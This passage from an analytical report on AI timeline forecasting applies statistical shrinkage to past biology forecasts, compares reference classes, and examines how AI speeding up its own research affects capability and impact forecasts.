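By November the group expected events to move faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

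All of these are capability forecasts. The panel's definition comes closest to impact because it requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price, but it doesn't require anyone to buy it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct. AI models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors checked it.

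Current forecasts of AI's impact are vaguer. On average, the panel's experts gave a 70% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 will be at least comparable to electricity's. The median forecast on Metaculus, from only 28 people, is that about 40% of working-age Americans will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% now.

### Putting the record into numbers

Timing ratios are easier to combine as logarithms. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite errors, but their average is 1.25, which looks late. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average zero.

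The natural logarithms of Collins's ratio of 0.47 and AlQuraishi's ratio of 0.2 are −0.76 and −1.61. Their average is −1.18, which gives a ratio of 0.31. Applying that full ratio would turn a ten-year AI forecast into a three-year one. Two cases don't justify such a large change, so statisticians would use shrinkage, which moves the average of a small sample back towards what they would have assumed without it.

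Suppose that the error in each field has two parts. One is a tendency that experts in all fields share, and the other is peculiar to the field. Let s be the typical size of the shared part, as we judge it before looking at any cases, and let τ be the typical size of the part peculiar to a field. If we assume no shared error on average and set s = 0.3, there are about two chances in three that the shared tendency alone would produce a ratio between 0.74 and 1.35. If τ = 0.8, the peculiarities of a field typically multiply or divide the wait by about 2.2. The weight on the two cases is then

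s² / (s² + τ²/2) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.32) ≈ 0.22

where the 2 is the number of cases. Multiplying −1.18 by 0.22 gives −0.26, which is the logarithm of 0.77. The ten-year forecast becomes 7.7 years.

To find the range, we add the remaining uncertainty about the shared tendency, s² × (1 − 0.22) = 0.07, to the uncertainty specific to AI, τ² = 0.64. The sum is 0.71, and its square root, 0.84, is the standard deviation. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.08, in each direction. A difference of 1.08 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.9, so dividing and multiplying 7.7 years by 2.9 gives a range of about 2.6 to 23 years.

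Both s and τ are assumptions, and other people could reasonably choose different values.

| s | τ | Weight on the two cases | Ten years becomes | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 7.7 years | 2.6–23 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 6.0 years | 1.9–18 years |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 8.8 years | 1.8–43 years |

The second row suits someone who is inclined to think experts in every field make the same mistake, and the third suits someone who thinks fields have little in common. In every row, the range around the forecast is much wider than the shift in its central estimate. Someone who has named a single year should therefore mainly become less sure of it and, secondarily, move it earlier.

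Most of that uncertainty comes from how much fields differ, not from the two cases. With s = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, the range would have been 3.3 to 30 years before we looked at either case.

Many AI forecasters already allow for this. Neither Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder nor the expert panel's forecast needs a wider range. In the 7.7-year example, the late end of the range is about nine times as far away as the early end, and the ratio is roughly the same for Kokotajlo's forecast, which has the narrowest range of the three. The expert panel's 75% date is three times as far away as its 25% date, almost exactly what the calculation would give.

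The change in the median is also modest for forecasts of only a few years. Multiplying the wait by 0.77 would move Metaculus's median from November 2030 to late 2029, and Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from January 2030 to spring 2029. The panel's forecast is longer, so its even-odds year would move further, from about 2057 to about 2050. New evidence about AI can easily move the short forecasts more than this adjustment would. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier in three months.

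Even the 7.7-year figure relies on a generous reading of the biological record. AlQuraishi revealed his ten-year expectation only after AlphaFold 2's result. If we instead use the ratio of 0.5 from the forecast he published in advance, the ten-year AI forecast becomes 8.5 years. If we also date the $1,000 genome by the institute's costs instead of Illumina's announcement, it becomes 8.8 years.

### The same exercise for an impact forecast

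A forecast that AI will change medical care by a stated amount within ten years can be compared with the genomic record. Gene therapy took nearly twice as long as Collins expected, and five of his other impact forecasts were overdue in 2026.

The final delays for those five are still unknown, so a statistician would work out how likely each possible shared delay was to produce one late arrival and five events still pending. Long delays fit this record much better than short ones, so the middle of the new forecast moves later. The late end of its range moves further than the middle, because the pending events set no upper limit on the delay. The early end should move less, since some kinds of impact, such as AI companies' revenue, have arrived ahead of forecast. The forecast also has to include some probability that the change never happens.

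The middle of an AI timeline forecast shouldn't move very far, because Collins made all six forecasts and based several of them on the same mistaken idea of how genes cause disease. Together they count for little more than a single case. Under the original assumptions, one case with a ratio of 1.9 would get a weight of only 0.12 and would lengthen a ten-year forecast to just under eleven years.

### Surprising cases and similar cases

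People remember AlphaFold 2 and the $1,000 genome partly because both arrived surprisingly early, which is a serious problem for the calculation. If experts across 15 fields had no shared tendency to be too slow or too fast, and the differences between fields were τ = 0.8, the two earliest arrivals would by chance have an average ratio of about 0.30. The ratio for the two biological cases is 0.31. Picking the two biggest surprises could therefore produce this record even if experts in general had no bias.

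One remedy is to add less memorable cases. Five other capability forecasts in genomics and protein structure have scores:

- the $100,000 genome (1.0)
- tests for a dozen conditions (1.0 or less)
- the first genes for common illnesses (about 1.2)
- IBM's petaflop computer (1.8)
- validated tests for common conditions (at least 3.2)

The seven ratios, including the original two, average about 0.94, which changes the ten-year forecast to 9.7 years. That leaves little reason to move an AI date earlier. A wide range is still justified, because the logarithms of the seven ratios have a standard deviation of 0.9, slightly more than the assumed τ.

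Adding cases helps less if they are alike. If any two of n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, the whole set is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.7, the twelve forecasts in the table of Collins's predictions would be worth about 1.4.

### Choosing the comparison

A different reference class can reverse the answer. Simon and Newell's early AI forecasts have a ratio of 3.9 for chess and at least 3.0 for machines that can do any human work. Using them instead of biology, under the same assumptions, would move a ten-year forecast to 13 years or more. Anyone who chooses the reference class after seeing what it implies can justify almost any date, so it is better to choose the class first, give a reason for the choice and show the result for at least one alternative.

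Recent forecasts about AI are the most natural choice because they can show what is peculiar to AI, which no biological case can. Many of them underestimated the speed of progress by more than any of the biology forecasts did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. A mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If joint work between a person and AI counts, the ratio of actual to forecast time is about 0.07. A forecaster who has taken such cases into account will learn little more about the middle of the forecast from genomes and proteins.

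### No agreed score for general AI

A GDT_TS above 90 meant the same thing to everyone at CASP. AI researchers have no comparable measure of general ability, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in current use. They describe one attempt to score general intelligence, which divides it into ten areas and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, but other forecasters use other tests.

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor." AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, defined the first as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the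 gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but neither definition requires adoption.

Adoption therefore can't account for the 69-year gap. Multiplying the wait until 2047 by 0.77 would move that date less than six years earlier, so choosing between two similar questions shifts the forecast about twelve times as much as applying the correction from biology.

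### If AI speeds up its own development

AI can help researchers build better AI, whereas cheap genomes didn't, at least directly, help engineers design better sequencing machines. This makes past technologies a poor guide to how long the next steps in AI will take. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

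Suppose a ten-year forecast assumes a steady pace. If the pace doubles immediately, the same progress takes five years, and the timing ratio is 0.5. If the pace doubles only after five years, the remaining half takes 2.5 years, for a total of 7.5 years. A forecaster who has already allowed for the doubling should make no further change.

How far the acceleration will go is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives forecasts of whether AI could soon compress six years of progress, equal to that between 2018 and 2024, into two. The figures appear to come from a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, run by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The 8% rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects.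 Six years of progress in two is a threefold acceleration, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic, if correct, is already a large part of the way to that rate.

Researchers disagree too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see more of the latest work but also have a stronger incentive to believe in it.

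Faster research may shorten the wait for impacts as well. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they began adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that very capable AI might help speed up its own adoption. But drug trials take time because researchers must wait to see how patients respond, even if a computer designed the drug, and AI research doesn't have this delay. Capability forecasts are therefore more likely than medical ones to come true early, and the gap between the two could grow.

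### Forecasters who have already corrected

Correcting a forecaster for having underestimated the speed of progress makes sense only if they still underestimate it. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the expert panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. He attributes his early errors partly to forecasting halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024. He says he had stopped by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Multiplying his current forecasts by 0.77 would correct the same mistake twice.

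According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd's median forecast for AGI on Metaculus also moved, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If Metaculus's more recent forecast of November 2030 proves right, the 2020 forecast will have a timing ratio of about 0.2, the same as AlQuraishi's, but the forecasters will have corrected most of that error themselves.

The expert panel seems to have corrected less. In spring 2026 it forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end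 of the year.

Other forecasters have predicted AI progress too early. Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it to take one to three times as long, or six to eighteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of what *AI 2027* had described. Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same proportion would have made these forecasts less accurate.

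The adjustment hardly matters for the shortest forecasts. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Multiplying a one-year wait by 0.77 shortens it by less than three months.

### Outside cases and models of AI

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often illustrated the value of outside cases with a story from the 1970s, when he was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The team's members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked a colleague on the team, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The colleague had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The team finished eight years later, so the work took about four times as long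 as its members had guessed.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended in 1979 that forecasters begin with the results of similar cases and then adjust for what is different about their own. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a practical method called reference class forecasting. He collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how much each exceeded its budget, and raises the new estimate until the risk of another overrun is acceptable. In guidance for the British transport department in 2004, he and a firm of consultants recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

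Their rail figures came from 46 projects. With 46 independent cases, the weight in the earlier formula would be 0.87 instead of 0.22. Planners can also expect the next railway to resemble earlier ones. The method works best with many similar cases, and AI forecasters have only a few dissimilar ones.

Critics of the method object that it ignores useful knowledge about the specific case. In 2007, for example, a forecaster who only extrapolated past sequencing costs would have missed the much faster machines already on sale. A detailed model of AI can include such knowledge.

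Lifland and colleagues provided a simple one in August, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

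The result is May 2028, but each input is open to challenge. A METR study measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speed-up was 1.2, the gain had to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date becomes May 2029. If instead the doubling time was eight months rather than five, the date becomes June 2029. Better measurements can narrow these disagreements, whereas nobody can rerun the Human Genome Project to get another case.

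A model can also describe the wrong mechanism precisely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced an earlier model by the same group and predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. In August 2026 the group found that three ways of setting up the new model gave similar dates. This was somewhat reassuring, but all three shared most of the model's other assumptions. Three months later, the estimated acceleration fell outside almost all of the model's predictions.

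A model based on current evidence about AI should usually set the middle of a capability forecast, because two biological cases are such weak evidence. The outside record is better for checking the range, since it shows how often well-informed people miss by a factor of two or more. In an impact forecast, outside cases deserve more weight for the steps that AI doesn't control, such as clinical trials and regulation.

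### Questions to put to a forecast

Anyone who reads a new AI timeline forecast can ask:

- Does it predict a capability or an impact? If someone derived an impact date from a capability date, how many years did they allow for adoption?
- What result would settle it, and who decides?
- Is the date the even-odds year, the single most likely year or just a year when the event is possible? Does it assume that AGI will arrive eventually, or that nobody will slow development down?
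- Where did the forecaster publish it, and how have their last few dated forecasts turned out?
- How much faster does the forecaster expect AI to make AI research, and is that already included in the date?
- Is the late end of an 80% range less than about nine times as far away as the early end? If so, what does the forecaster know that people in other fields did not?
- Does the forecaster gain money, attention or support if others believe the date?
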